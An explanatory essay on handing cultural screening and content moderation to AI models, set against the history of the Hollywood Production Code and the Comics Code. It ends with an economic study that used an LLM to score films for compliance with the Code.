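# Delegating cultural gatekeeping to AI and the lessons of past censorship boards

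## What is cultural gatekeeping, and what does handing it to a model involve?

Cultural gatekeeping is deciding which books, films, songs, articles and posts reach an audience. Publishers, film studios, record companies, museums and scholarly journals all do it, if only because people make far more than these bodies can issue or show. The social psychologist Kurt Lewin introduced the idea of gatekeeping in 1943, and journalism researchers later used it to explain how the press selects news from the day's events. Janssen and Verboord (2015), in *Cultural Mediators and Gatekeepers*, describe cultural gatekeeping as a judgment on whether to admit a person or a work to a cultural field. A gatekeeper can be any person, routine or institution that decides what gets through, according to *Gatekeeping (Gatekeeping Theory)*, a university page by AURA Lab.

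Software fits that definition. Publishers, platforms, schools and journals now use AI models to make some of these decisions or to advise the people who make them. Many of the newer systems run on large language models (LLMs), which are trained on vast amounts of text and can answer questions about a passage. Much of the work is prior screening, which means checking a work against rules or a standard before it reaches the public. States have kept censors for centuries, and in the twentieth century Hollywood and the American comics industry each set up an office to check their own output against a written code.

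### What a gatekeeper can do to a work, and why

A gatekeeper can refuse a work, require changes to it, label it or rank it lower. Required changes are hard to spot from outside because the public sees only the finished version. Janssen and Verboord point out that cultural industries regularly alter works as they pass through, and that people at one stage reshape a song or a book based on their guess about what the next gatekeeper will think of it. A label, such as an age rating on a film, leaves the work intact and tells the audience who it suits. This is usually called classification, which is unrelated to the "classifiers" described below.

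When an algorithm demotes a work by ranking it lower, the effect is like moving a book to the back shelf of a bookshop. The EU's Digital Services Act counts demotion, along with removal, as content moderation, meaning a platform's handling of what its users post (quoted in full in Wisniak's *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, 2025). The author may never find out that the work was demoted. Global Network Initiative's *Navigating AI Moderation and the Risks to Free Expression* (2025), which summarizes a discussion among the group's members, describes quiet demotion as an invisible layer of moderation that escapes oversight.

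Gatekeepers usually screen for one or more of three reasons. The first is to obey the law. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, restricted over 84 million items in Indonesia in half a year under that country's rules on gambling content, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). The second is to protect their own reputation or a customer's. YouTube trained models to find hate and swearing in videos so that advertisers' brands would not appear beside them, according to Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach's *Algorithmic content moderation* (2020). The third is to select for quality, as an editor does with manuscripts. Janssen and Verboord add that most decisions mix political, commercial and aesthetic motives.

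A model may serve any of these purposes. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a model designed to apply whatever rule the customer writes, and suggests that a gaming forum might use it to find posts about cheating, or a review site to find fake reviews. A publisher could give it a rule against blasphemy or one against dull opening chapters, though it might not apply either rule well.

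Janssen and Verboord treat censorship by governments and laws as a different role from gatekeeping. The distinction is clear enough between a state censor and a poetry editor, but much less clear for a publisher who turns down a novel because a law might apply to it.

### From rule to appeal

Most screening systems, human or automated, go through the same stages. Someone writes a rule. A reader or a tool flags passages that may break it. A threshold sets how strong the suspicion must be to trigger action. A person may review what the tool has flagged, a decision follows, and the author may be able to appeal.

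In an invented novel, *Low Water*, a seventeen-year-old girl tells the story of her brother's heroin addiction. The publisher, also invented, sells to school libraries and doesn't allow its books to encourage drug use.

A human reader might read all 300 pages over a weekend. She marks chapter 4, where the brother's dealer calls the drug the best friend he ever had, and chapter 11, which describes a little too exactly how the brother prepares a dose. By chapter 20 the dealer is dead, and she erases the first mark because nobody who finishes the book would take his speech as advice. Chapter 11 still bothers her. Her threshold depends on her temperament, the publisher's last scandal and how tired she is by Sunday evening. She takes the page to the editor, who calls the author, and the author cuts two sentences. If the editor had refused the book, the author could have argued, appealed to someone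 more senior or tried another publisher.

Now the publisher replaces the reader with an LLM. An employee pastes the rule into a prompt, the written input that a model works from, and software feeds in the novel a few pages at a time. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) sets out the arrangement formally. The input joins an instruction, the policy and the content. From it the model produces a probability *p* that the content breaks the policy, and the operator compares *p* with a threshold τ. The software flags a passage when

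$$p = \Pr(\text{violation} \mid \text{instruction, policy, content}) \ge \tau$$

Suppose the dealer's speech scores 0.91, the dose 0.74, and a dreamy paragraph in chapter 2, where the girl envies her brother's calm, 0.38. With the threshold τ at 0.7, the editor receives the speech and the dose, but not the sixteen chapters that undo the speech. She could read those herself, but the publisher bought the system so that she would not have to. The speech is a false positive, an acceptable item that the system wrongly flags. If the paragraph in chapter 2 does make the drug attractive, it is a false negative, a breach that the system misses. Lowering τ to 0.3 would catch it, along with many harmless pages. The human reader acted only on the dose, and no threshold can reproduce that result, because the speech scores higher than the dose. Raising τ to 0.8, for example, would lose the dose and keep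 the speech.

The publisher could instead give the model the whole novel at once, which current models can handle, and that should help with the dealer. But *Case as Judge* (2026) notes that LLM judgments vary with input length and the position of the relevant part, and that a minor change in a rule's wording can reverse the decision on the same content.

Operators do change their thresholds in practice. Meta estimated that one to two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. It then required more confidence before removing a post and switched off some faulty systems. It reported that by the end of March 2025 it had halved its mistakes in the United States, while the amount of rule-breaking material on its platforms stayed about the same in most categories.

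Handing screening to a model is therefore a matter of degree. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) reports that automated classifiers already do the first screening on the large platforms, while people mostly handle edge cases and appeals or label training data. Members of the Global Network Initiative reported that staff now use LLMs to help manage the appeals as well. A model can also write the rules. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) describes a system that researches and drafts a moderation policy from a one-sentence brief. In several categories of advertising, its drafts provided much of the benefit of expert-written rules.

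How much control a platform loses by delegating editorial discretion to AI depends on the arrangement, though a law article, *Machine Manipulation*, argues that the platform necessarily loses control of what it presents. An editor who reads every flagged passage keeps control over refusals but not over what the tool lets through. Delegation changes how errors spread in every arrangement, because a bad setting affects the judgment of every novel that month, rather than the one a tired reader misjudges. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes a single bug that more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for a short time in late 2025.

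### Four kinds of tool

The crudest tool is a word list. Software flags any text that contains a banned word, regardless of context. A list with "heroin" on it would flag half the pages of *Low Water* and, if it also matched parts of words, any novel that uses the word "heroine". Gorwa and colleagues describe the same problem with swear words that appear inside innocent ones, and add that users work out what is on the list and change their spelling to avoid it. Gahntz (2023), in *AI’s Content Moderation Moment is Here*, gives the example of the image generator Midjourney, which for a time refused any request containing the word "cervix".

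Fingerprint matching compares a new file with files that someone has already judged. The software turns each known file into a short string of data, called a hash, and checks the hash of every upload against the collection. Platforms use perceptual hashing, which works from features such as shapes and sound frequencies, so a cropped or watermarked copy still matches. After a gunman livestreamed his attack on a mosque in Christchurch in 2019, Facebook blocked about 1.2 million copies of the video at upload in 24 hours. But a hash only identifies a recording and doesn't show why someone is using it. A news report, a parody and a pirated copy can all contain the same clip. Matching would be useless on the first submission of *Low Water*, since no earlier file exists, but after a ban it could stop every later copy.

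A trained classifier can deal with new material. People label thousands of examples as acceptable or not, and the training process adjusts a model until its scores agree with the labels. The model is never given the written rule, so it has to infer the rule from the examples and needs retraining whenever the rule changes, as OpenAI notes about its own older classifiers. The context such a model can use depends on what the examples contained. Perspective, a Google tool that scores comments for "toxicity", was first trained on comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where volunteer editors argue about articles. There is little reason to trust its score for a dealer's monologue in a novel, which does not much resemble those arguments. A classifier that has only the text also cannot tell whether a slur comes from an enemy of a group or from one of its members.

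The newest approach is to give an LLM the written rule along with the work, which Neumann and colleagues call "policy-as-prompt". Its attraction is that people can change the screening by editing a sentence. An LLM can also use far more of the context inside a text, such as who is speaking and whether the narrator approves, and it can give reasons for its decisions. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) had models explain each decision and quote the exact policy wording behind it. The models were asked for this only after they had decided, so their explanations don't prove how they reached their decisions.

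Neumann and colleagues doubt that the rule governs the model as firmly as it appears to. The publisher's prompt is one of several layers of instructions, and those from the company that built the model take priority over it. OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform its rule-reading model, which is also slow and expensive to run. OpenAI therefore uses small, fast classifiers to choose what the larger model examines, so a work they miss never reaches that model.

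Context outside the text is a problem for all four. Participants in the Global Network Initiative discussion found that AI tools do fairly well on nudity, which can be judged from the image alone, but much worse on misinformation, which takes outside knowledge to judge. Wisniak found that accuracy dropped sharply on satire and reclaimed slurs. Models have improved a good deal since she wrote in April 2025, but they still have only what they learned in training and what the operator supplies. Operators can supply more context. The sample prompt in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, for example, includes the user's name, biography and stated country, though a novelist might not want a publisher's software to consider those details.

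### Three effects to look for

A chilling effect occurs when people hold back lawful or permitted work because they fear a penalty or a refusal. American lawyers use the term more narrowly. For Youn (2013), it occurs when a government's action indirectly deters a speaker from exercising rights under the First Amendment, which protects speech. The book chapter *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era* also includes chilling by companies and technology, and this wider sense is the useful one when the screener is a publisher. For example, the writer of *Low Water* might leave addiction out of her next book. Evidence of a chilling effect would be a fall in permitted material among writers who face the screening, with no such fall among similar writers who do not.

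Homogenization means works becoming more alike in theme, form or viewpoint. In October 2025 the free-expression monitors of the United Nations and three regional bodies warned in their *Joint Declaration on AI, Freedom of Expression and Media Freedom* that AI moderation built on biased data risks causing this, but they offered no measurement of it. Evidence would be that screened works become measurably more alike after screening begins, and by more than comparable unscreened works do over the same years.

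Capture happens when a screening body comes to serve a particular group's interests instead of its stated purpose. YouTube's copyright-matching system, Content ID, lets rights holders either take down a matching video or collect a share of its advertising money, and leaves the uploader with little recourse. Gorwa and colleagues call it highly tilted towards the copyright holders. But YouTube arguably built it to pacify them, in which case it still serves its purpose. Decisions that favour one group without a reason in the written rule would be evidence of capture.

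### Mistakes that the public never sees

Prior screening makes mistaken refusals harder to notice than mistaken approvals. If the publisher lets *Low Water* through and a parent finds the dose in chapter 11, the publisher will hear about it, and the local newspaper may too. If the publisher turns the novel down over the dealer's speech, no reader complains, because no reader has heard of the book. The author knows about the refusal but can't easily tell whether it was a mistake, since publishers often give no reasons. A screener who responds to complaints will therefore tend to become stricter.

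Something similar happens when online content is removed automatically. EFF, a digital-rights group, cites a 2020 Human Rights Watch report on the deletion of extremist videos, some of which documented atrocities. Human Rights Watch concluded that nobody could know how much evidence of serious crimes was being lost.

An operator that keeps what it removes can check a sample of it. Meta does this to estimate precision, the share of removals that were correct (*Precision*, 2025), and its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts that share at around 91% on Facebook in the first half of 2026. A publisher could do the same by paying someone to reread a few dozen rejected manuscripts a year. Llansó (2020) raises a more basic objection to filtering in *No amount of “AI” in content moderation will solve filtering’s prior-restraint problem*, which is that people need the filter's clearance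 before they can speak, however accurate it is. Sampling also misses works that authors never submitted, so evidence of a chilling effect has to come from outside the screener's files.

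## How did Hollywood and the comics industry screen their own work?

American film studios and comic-book publishers screened their own work mainly because they feared that governments would otherwise do it. Each industry wrote a self-regulatory code for content, and its own office enforced the code by giving a seal of approval to works that met the rules. The codes were not law, but they had force because each industry had a chokepoint in distribution that nearly every work had to pass through. Films depended on big-city theatres, and comics depended on the wholesalers who supplied newsstands.

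### How the studios came to have a code

Chicago created the first municipal board of film censors in 1907, and several states set up their own boards over the next decade. The Mutual Film Corporation, a Detroit distributor, sued over the cost and trouble of submitting its films to Ohio's censors. It lost in 1915, when the U.S. Supreme Court held that showing films was "a business, pure and simple" and not part of the press. The justices accepted that films could convey ideas, as Koppes (2012) explains in *Show Stoppers*, but thought them "capable of evil", especially because men, women and children watched them together. The ruling stood until 1952.

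During the 1920s, seven of the forty-eight states and many cities had film censors. Those places accounted for more than 60% of the studios' domestic sales, according to the film historian Richard Maltby in *The Production Code and the Hays Office*. A board usually cut or banned a film after the studio had paid to make it, and each board had its own standards.

In 1922 the large film companies founded a trade association, the Motion Picture Producers and Distributors of America. It was known as the Hays Office after its president, Will Hays, a Republican politician who resigned as Postmaster General to run it. That year he organized the campaign against a censorship referendum in Massachusetts and won by 563,173 votes to 208,252. No major state passed a film censorship law afterwards, but Hays never managed to abolish the existing boards, so in 1927 the association published a voluntary list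 for producers, known as the "Don'ts and Be Carefuls". A committee under Irving Thalberg, who ran production at MGM, had compiled it from the cuts that state and foreign censors made.

Sound made it expensive for producers to ignore the association's advice about censorship. A local censor could cut a scene from a silent film without much harm, but a cut in an early talking picture put the voices out of sync with the lips. Producers began to want firm advice before they started shooting. They also wanted looser rules, because they thought dialogue could handle delicate subjects that silent film had to avoid. Thalberg drafted a code that assumed films merely entertain people and follow their taste, while Daniel Lord, a Jesuit priest, drafted a rival code that assumed films could improve people or corrupt them. The Production Code that the association published on 31 March 1930 was mostly a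 list of prohibitions, with three of Lord's principles at the top, including one that no picture could "lower the moral standards of those who see it".

At first the studios did not have to submit their scripts, and a jury of production heads from the member studios settled any disagreement with the association's staff. The jury usually sided with the studio, because each juror knew that he might soon need the others' votes. Then the Depression cut weekly attendance from about 80 million in 1930 to 55 million in 1933. Koppes compares the studios to a cartel. All of them gained if Hollywood looked respectable, but any one could gain more by releasing something racier than its rivals. In September 1932 Jason Joy, who had been advising the studios on the Code, warned Hays that 24 of the most prominent films among the 111 then in production dealt with illicit sex.

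Catholic bishops threatened a boycott in the spring of 1934, and on 13 June the association's board gave in. It renamed the advisory office the Production Code Administration and put Joseph Breen, a Catholic publicist who already worked for Hays, in charge. It abolished the jury, so a producer who disagreed with Breen could appeal only to the board, in New York. The member companies agreed not to release any film without Breen's certificate, and the board soon added a $25,000 fine for breaking the agreement.

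### From script to seal

Studios sent scripts to Breen's office and received a letter within 72 hours. The letters were detailed and often suggested changes that would resolve the objections. This practice predates Breen's new title. The Chiseler's *Annals of Censorship #1* reprints a letter to Jack Warner about *Wild Boys of the Road*, a 1933 film about homeless teenagers. The staff objected that a character called Aunt Carrie kept a brothel and suggested that she run a speakeasy instead.

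Breen's letters listed breaches of the Code, predicted what state and foreign censors would cut, and warned about scenes that might anger influential people, which the association called "industry policy". Maltby finds that Breen separated these remarks less and less after 1934, so a writer might well have mistaken a guess about the British censors for a rule. Later audiences have likewise attributed the single beds of Hollywood's married couples to the Code, when the demand came from the British Board of Film Censors.

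Writers then bargained with Breen's office, putting in lines they expected to lose in the hope of trading them for others. Breen told Warner that the story of *Each Dawn I Die* was "thoroughly and completely unacceptable", which Maltby reads as an opening bid. Breen did reject some scripts outright, including a crime story called *Killers on Parole* in 1935, but only rarely. When the director Josef von Sternberg described a scene as a "romantic interlude", Breen replied, in much coarser language, that the office could help him make a film about adultery if he would call it that. *Censorship and Self-Regulation* reports that he told a new employee not to bother reading the Code, because "I am the Code!" The Code did leave him wide discretion, since one of its principles covered divine, natural and human law.

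On paper he had much less power. He could refuse only the seal on a finished film, and everything before that was advice. The association never collected the $25,000 fine, and Maltby thinks that trying to do so would probably have broken the antitrust laws. The studios took the advice because the major companies controlled the most profitable theatres. According to Koppes, their chains owned only about a fifth of American theatres but earned between 50% and 80% of the revenue from showing films. An independent producer could legally release a film without a seal but would then struggle to find a profitable theatre to show it. Sensible producers also settled arguments at the script stage, because the studio had spent the whole budget by the time the office judged a finished film.

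### One film's file

*His Girl Friday*, Howard Hawks's comedy about a newspaper editor who tries to keep his star reporter and former wife from leaving, was a remake of *The Front Page*. On 24 August 1939 Breen wrote to Harry Cohn, the head of Columbia Pictures, that the script was broadly acceptable. Across that letter and a separate one he raised six points:

- British censors would not pass a film in which any character was insane, which was a problem for Earl Williams, the condemned man in the story.
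- States and countries without the death penalty nearly always cut gallows scenes, so the studio should shoot a spare version.
- Censors would probably cut Williams's talk of "production for use only" and of ending the profit system.
- The word "lousy" had to go.
- Nothing should suggest that Mollie Malloy, a friend of Williams, was a prostitute.
- The story might offend newspapermen.

Only the points about "lousy" and Mollie Malloy were Breen's own demands. The rest were forecasts of how somebody else would react.

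Five days later he met Hawks and the producer, Sam Briskin. They agreed to play Williams as "a confused soul" instead of a madman, and to cut the drunken journalists. The phrase "production for use" stayed in, and the reporter uses it in the finished film to explain why Williams fired his gun. Maltby calls the exchange unremarkable, so it shows how the office usually worked better than the famous quarrels do. Columbia knew the rules, and Maltby thinks a word like "lousy" got into the script only because a writer was careless.

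Films could still suggest sex indirectly. Before Breen's time, Joy had argued that studios needed ways of showing things from which a sophisticated viewer could draw conclusions and an innocent one could not. In *Dead End* (1937), a woman's cough may mean tuberculosis, though scraps of dialogue suggest a venereal disease. *Censorship?*, a Los Angeles Times article on Breen's letters, reports that the office would not let the police captain in *Casablanca* grant visas in exchange for sex, yet few adults miss what he wants in his scenes with the young Bulgarian couple. Matthew Bernstein, writing on David Bordwell's website on cinema (2015), points to Preston Sturges's comedies of the 1940s, which the office passed even though they are full of seduction and make fun of marriage throughout.

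### Was 1934 a clean break?

Maltby argues that the studios and the office that administered the Code worked out its conventions by trial and error throughout the early 1930s, and that films changed gradually. He disputes nearly all of the industry's own account, in which the studios signed the Code in 1930, ignored it for four years and reformed when Breen arrived. Many histories repeat that account, and film fans still call the talking pictures of 1930 to 1934 "pre-Code".

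Maltby's evidence comes from the association's correspondence. The studios had to submit scripts from September 1931, and that same month their producers' association resolved to make no more gangster films. Howard Hughes reworked *Scarface* four times before it passed. In March 1933 the office replaced "it is recommended" with "it is inadmissible" in its letters, and the studios held back films such as *Baby Face* for heavy revision. Breen was in practice running the operation from August 1933. In April 1934 the producers' jury, though usually lenient, rejected MGM's new *Tarzan* film. Maltby counts about twenty-five films that made the period's reputation, roughly 1% of what Hollywood released in those years.

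Maltby also explains why the industry preferred to describe a sudden conversion in July 1934 rather than four years of slow adjustment. Independent theatre owners and Protestant reformers were asking for federal regulation, and a sudden conversion was a better answer to them. Mae West's *It Ain't No Sin* fits his account well. Breen rejected it on 2 June 1934, and Paramount re-edited it within four days. New York's censors then turned it down, and it received a seal in August as *Belle of the Nineties*. Maltby notes that Paramount made the larger changes in early June, before the board had voted for the new system.

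Some things did change that summer, though. MGM had to drop its plan to film *The Postman Always Rings Twice*, and over the next few years Breen refused seals to many older films that studios wanted to reissue. In August he told Hays that good scripts had never outnumbered doubtful ones by so much, although he had every reason to report success. Koppes accepts that enforcement had been tightening but still regards the end of the jury as an especially important change. Flinders University Library, which hosts the association's files, goes further than most historians and calls the term "pre-Code" completely inaccurate, but Maltby is one of the archive's two chief researchers, so the library's view is not independent of his. He makes a strong case that the screening tightened in steps, but the letters are weaker evidence of how fast the films themselves changed.

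### The Comics Code

Twenty years later the comics industry borrowed Hollywood's approach. Comics cost ten cents, children bought most of them, and horror was booming. Ferrara (2026), in *Studying Comics at Scale with Artificial Intelligence*, trained a model to predict a comic's genre from its cover and ran it on thousands of scanned issues. The model classified 2% of covers from 1942–45 as horror, and 26% of those from 1950–56. It was about 70% accurate in testing, so these shares are rough.

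Fredric Wertham, a psychiatrist who treated troubled children, attacked comics in magazines for years and then in a book, *Seduction of the Innocent* (1954). A Senate subcommittee on juvenile delinquency held three days of hearings in New York in April and June of that year. Wertham testified that "Hitler was a beginner compared to the comic-book industry". Hastings (2022), in *The Senate Comic Book Hearings of 1954*, notes that most other experts disagreed with him about delinquency. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a psychiatrist's claim in the hearing record that comics had influenced "every single delinquent or disturbed child we studied". But about nine in ten American children read comics, so nearly every delinquent would have been a reader whether or not comics were harmful.

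The senators also questioned William Gaines, the publisher of EC Comics, about whether a cover with a woman's severed head was in good taste. Afterwards he invited other publishers to a meeting, hoping they would pay for public relations and research into delinquency. They first voted to ban the words "crime", "horror" and "terror" from titles, which would have ended his best sellers, and he walked out. According to *"Operation Clean-Up" and After*, a history of the campaign against comics, the others formed the Comics Magazine Association of America in September. They hired Charles Murphy, a New York magistrate, who said that in nine years on the bench he had never known anyone connected with a case to blame a youngster's misdeeds on comics. He took the job on condition that the members cancel their horror titles, and they dropped 35 before the code existed.

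The association announced the Comics Code in late October 1954, with 41 rules. Good had to defeat evil in every story. Publishers could not show police, judges or officials in ways that weakened respect for authority. The code banned vampires, werewolves and the walking dead, and artists had to draw women without exaggerating their figures.

Murphy and five reviewers read the original artwork and asked for changes before it went to the printer. They stamped each page they approved, photographed it on microfilm, and checked it against the published comic some months later. Breen's staff usually caught problems in a typed script, but Murphy's reviewers saw a story after the artist had drawn it. By late December the office had reviewed 400 issues, rejected 126 stories and made publishers replace 5,656 drawings, or about fourteen an issue. Murphy said that a quarter of the changes were "to de-emphasize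 feminine curves". These figures are a poor guide to a normal year, because the office published them itself when it badly needed to look strict, and some of the material it was reviewing predated the Code.

### Who could do without the seal

The association's president, John Goldwater of Archie Comics, maintained that distributors would not block comics without the seal, since doing so might be illegal. Gaines stayed out of the association at first, but the distributors he canvassed refused to handle EC's comics without the seal. He joined at the end of 1954 because, he said, he would otherwise have had to close his offices.

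Dell, the largest comics publisher, never joined the Comics Code system. It sold 435 million comics in 1953, and its publisher, George Delacorte, did not want his company's name beside those of publishers he thought less worthy. But people began to suspect comics without the Code's seal, which put pressure on him, and from March 1955 Dell printed its own "Pledge to Parents". Gilberton, which published *Classics Illustrated*, also stayed out, arguing that its products were not comic books. In practice a publisher could do without the seal if wholesalers already trusted its comics. The seal may also have been of little use to parents. In 1956 a committee in Cincinnati objected at least in part to 105 of the 203 sealed comics it read, but to only 10 of the 65 unsealed ones.

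Gaines's last fight with Murphy was over "Judgment Day", a story EC first published in 1953. An astronaut inspects a planet of robots, where the orange ones keep the blue ones in poor housing and bad jobs, and decides that the planet is not ready to join the galactic republic. In the final panel he takes off his helmet, revealing that he is black. Gaines chose the story in 1955 to replace another that the office had rejected. Murphy told him to change the last panel, although the Code had no rule against black heroes and banned attacks on any racial group. Gaines threatened to tell the press, and Murphy gave way. The story ran in an issue dated February 1956. Gaines then gave up comic books and put his effort into *Mad*, which he had turned into a magazine. This account comes largely from EC's side, but the text of the Code confirms that no rule forbade a black hero. An editor can fight over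 one panel if he notices the demand and can threaten to go to the press. Most of the 5,656 replaced drawings probably went through without an argument.

### Why comics sales collapsed

Monthly comic book sales fell from about 80 million copies to 40 million between 1954 and 1955, according to Kidman's *Self-Regulation through Distribution* (2015). By 1956, more than half of the publishers had closed and two-thirds of the roughly 600 titles on newsstands had disappeared. *"Operation Clean-Up" and After* gives similar sales figures but shows titles falling by only about a fifth, from 364 in July 1954 to 293 in May 1956. Neither source explains the difference, which may come from different ways of counting a title.

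The Code probably did not cause most of the fall in comic book sales, although some writers have blamed it. Sales were already falling when the publishers met, and the first comics with its seal came out in early 1955. Crime and horror comics sold about 20 million copies a month before the hearings. Even if all of those sales had disappeared and no child had bought a different comic instead, that would account for only half of the loss.

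The wider campaign against comics did more damage than the industry's own code. Many wholesalers refused EC's comics within weeks of the hearings, months before the industry introduced its seal of approval. By July 1955, thirteen states had banned some kinds of comics or restricted their sale. The trade magazine *Printers' Ink* attributed the decline to the drive against horror and added that the more solid titles were selling well.

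Comics surely lost some readers to television. But television was already spreading quickly in 1953, when Dell's sales rose by 40 million copies, and it doesn't explain why small publishers suffered so much more than large ones.

Kidman argues that public anger was one problem among many, and that the publishers who survived were mostly those who controlled how their comics reached newsstands. Small publishers told the *Wall Street Journal* at the time that "no one but the bigger fellows is making any money". In her view, trouble in the market may have helped to bring about the censorship, and the large publishers then used the Code to push out weaker competitors and stabilize the business. Her argument about distribution is convincing because it accounts for which publishers closed and which did not. Her claim that the Code helped to rescue the industry is harder to test, because there was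 no American comics industry without the Code to compare it with. Distribution also explains which publishers failed better than it explains why children bought half as many comics. Most likely, several causes together reduced demand, and control of the wholesalers determined which publishers survived.

### How the codes lost their force

The studios' control of theatres gave Breen's seal its value, but it also led the Justice Department to sue the major studios in 1938. The suit alleged, among other things, that they used the Code to censor the whole industry and hold back competitors. The association responded by narrowing the office's authority, and political subjects became a little easier to film. In 1948 the Supreme Court ruled against the studios in the Paramount case, and over the following years they had to separate from their theatre chains. Those theatres could then book films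 without a seal because they no longer answered to a parent studio.

Koppes reports that foreign films rose from 19% of the features that the major companies showed in 1946 to 43% in 1956. The Italian film *The Miracle* led to the case in which the Supreme Court overturned its Mutual Film ruling in 1952 and gave films the protection of the First Amendment. Joseph Burstyn, a distributor outside the Hays system, brought the case. The major studios had never tried to overturn Mutual Film, and Koppes suggests that the threat of state censorship had been useful to them because it gave every studio a reason to accept discipline.

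In 1953 Otto Preminger released *The Moon Is Blue*, a mild sex comedy, after Breen's office had refused it a seal, and it made good money. Breen's system had depended on the studios' theatres and on the fear of government censors. Both weakened within about five years, so it is hard to tell which loss mattered more. Attendance was collapsing at the same time, partly because of television, which gave studios a commercial reason to make bolder films. The industry replaced the Code with age ratings in 1968.

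The Comics Code lasted longer because newsstands remained the main place to buy comics. In 1971 a federal health department asked Marvel for a story about the dangers of drugs. Marvel put one into *Spider-Man*, and the Code office refused the seal because the story showed drug use at all. Marvel published the story in three issues without the seal. Readers liked them, and the office amended its rules the same year to allow stories that showed addiction as a vicious habit.

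During the 1970s and 1980s, more and more sales moved to specialist comic shops, whose owners ordered what their customers wanted and had no reason to look for a seal. Many of those customers were adults. When the Code office refused an issue of *Swamp Thing* in 1984, DC Comics continued the series without the seal, and two years later it published *Watchmen* and *The Dark Knight Returns*, also without it. Marvel left the Code in 2001, and DC and Archie followed in 2011. By then Archie had been printing the seal on comics it no longer submitted for approval.

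## Did past censorship change works that nobody banned?

Breen's office rejected few scripts outright, and the comics reviewers mostly asked for new drawings. A list of banned works would therefore leave out most of what the two offices did, as well as every script that writers dropped because they expected objections.

Economists have tried to measure censorship's effects on works that nobody banned by comparing works or people a censor could reach with similar ones beyond the censor's reach. Four of their studies cover the Production Code, the Catholic Church's censorship of printers in Venice, its censorship of scholars across Italy, and the hunt for communists in Hollywood in the 1950s. In each case the researchers report changes well beyond the banned works, though the evidence is much stronger for some changes than for others.

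### What changed in the films that passed

Jia and Strömberg (2025), in *Moral Regulation and Cultural Production*, asked whether American films changed when enforcement of the Code tightened in July 1934. They used a regression discontinuity, a design that looks for a jump at a cutoff. The analyst fits one trend line to the films from before the date and another to the films from after it, then measures the gap between the two lines where they meet. The textbook form is

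$$Y_i = a + b\,t_i + \tau D_i + c\,t_i D_i + e_i$$

where $Y_i$ is a film's score, $t_i$ is its release date counted from the cutoff, $D_i$ is 1 for films after the cutoff and 0 for films before it, and $e_i$ is everything else about the film. The jump is τ. Tastes and technology usually drift, so a film from the spring of 1934 and one from the following spring should be much alike unless something abrupt happened in between.

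Jia and Strömberg compared American films with foreign ones, because a sudden change that also appeared abroad could hardly be due to the Code. They found that American films complied with the Code much more closely after 1935 and continued to for two decades.

That much is unsurprising, since Breen's staff read the scripts. But the films also changed in ways that no rule mentioned. Leading characters became less likely to be women or working class, and the films' politics became more conservative. Many of the stories that had caused trouble in the early 1930s were about women who used sex to get ahead, and a writer could avoid arguments over a heroine's love life by writing about a cowboy instead.

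According to Jia and Strömberg, studios made their dramas more compliant, and they also made fewer of them and more westerns and action films, which broke the rules less often. This shift between genres is the best sign in the study that studios were avoiding trouble on their own initiative, because Breen could ask for changes to a drama but it wasn't his job to ask for a western instead. The same shift may largely explain the loss of female leads.

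Companies with larger markets responded more strongly to censorship, presumably because they had more to lose. So did immigrant directors, perhaps because they felt less able to argue, though studios may instead have given them the kinds of film that needed the most changes to satisfy censors.

The sharp jump in the average score fits poorly with the history Maltby reconstructed from the association's letters. He traced the scandalous reputation of the early 1930s to only about twenty-five films, or 1% of Hollywood's output. If only those films had broken the rules, the average would barely have moved. The large jump suggests that ordinary films were breaking the rules too, at least as a modern reader understands them.

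However, his letters show the office getting stricter from 1931, and Senses of Cinema, a film journal, also rejects the claim that nobody enforced the Code before 1934. This earlier tightening doesn't invalidate the design, but it would affect the trend line for the earlier films, so the jump would measure only part of the Code's effect.

The foreign comparison also can't separate the Code's effect from the effects of other changes inside America. The Catholic boycott campaign peaked in the same months and might have scared the studios into making cleaner films for a while even if Breen had never got his new title.

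### Can a model score a film from its plot summary?

To measure compliance, Jia and Strömberg used an LLM to analyze plot summaries from the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), where users write many of the entries. In effect, they used it to judge films as Breen had decades earlier, but without the scripts or the films themselves. The Japanese economics blog himaginary reproduces two of their examples: *Baby Face*, about a woman who sleeps her way up through a New York bank, and *All About Eve*, about a young actress who lies her way into an older star's place.

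| | *Baby Face* (1933) | *All About Eve* (1950) |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with the Code | 2 | 8 |
| Political score | 6 | 3 |
| Leading character | Woman, working class | Woman, middle class |
| Main reasons for the compliance score | Seduction, no moral punishment, cynical tone | The story condemns the bad behaviour, resolves morally and has no explicit content |

A film with a higher compliance score was closer to the Code. A higher political score seems to mean a more progressive film, since the model's reasons for its scores included female sexual agency for *Baby Face* and a lack of egalitarian themes for *All About Eve*.

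Most people would put the two films in that order, but the reasons are more doubtful. Eve wins the theatre's top prize, and in the last scene another young schemer tries on her cloak in front of a mirror. By then a critic has a hold over Eve, so she does suffer some consequences, but a strict reader could easily say that the film lets her get away with it. It is also hard to tell from a summary whether a film has explicit content, because summaries describe the plot and mostly leave out what the camera shows.

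The score of 2 for *Baby Face* may be based on a version that hardly anyone saw in 1933. The studio trimmed the film before releasing it that year. Archivists found an uncut print in 2004, and a summary written since then may describe either version.

The most serious worry is that modern film fans divide the 1930s at July 1934. They call the earlier talking pictures "pre-Code", seek them out for their sex and crime, and may well play up both when they write a summary. The LLM has presumably also read a great deal about how notorious *Baby Face* was. Both biases would create a jump at the date where the researchers were looking for one. Comparison with foreign films would not correct for this, because nobody calls a French film from 1933 "pre-Code". Some errors would have the opposite effect. A summary of *Casablanca* that says outright that the police captain trades visas for sex would make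 a film with a seal look as if it broke the Code.

One check would be to remove titles, names and dates from the summaries before the model scores them. Another would be to compare the scores with the office's decisions. Breen refused to let studios reissue many of their older films, so those films should score lower than the ones he cleared.

The findings about things the Code never mentioned are based on more reliable measurements than the compliance score is. A summary nearly always shows whether the main character is a woman, and usually whether that character works in a factory or owns one. Identifying the genre also takes little moral judgment.

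### Printers who avoided living authors

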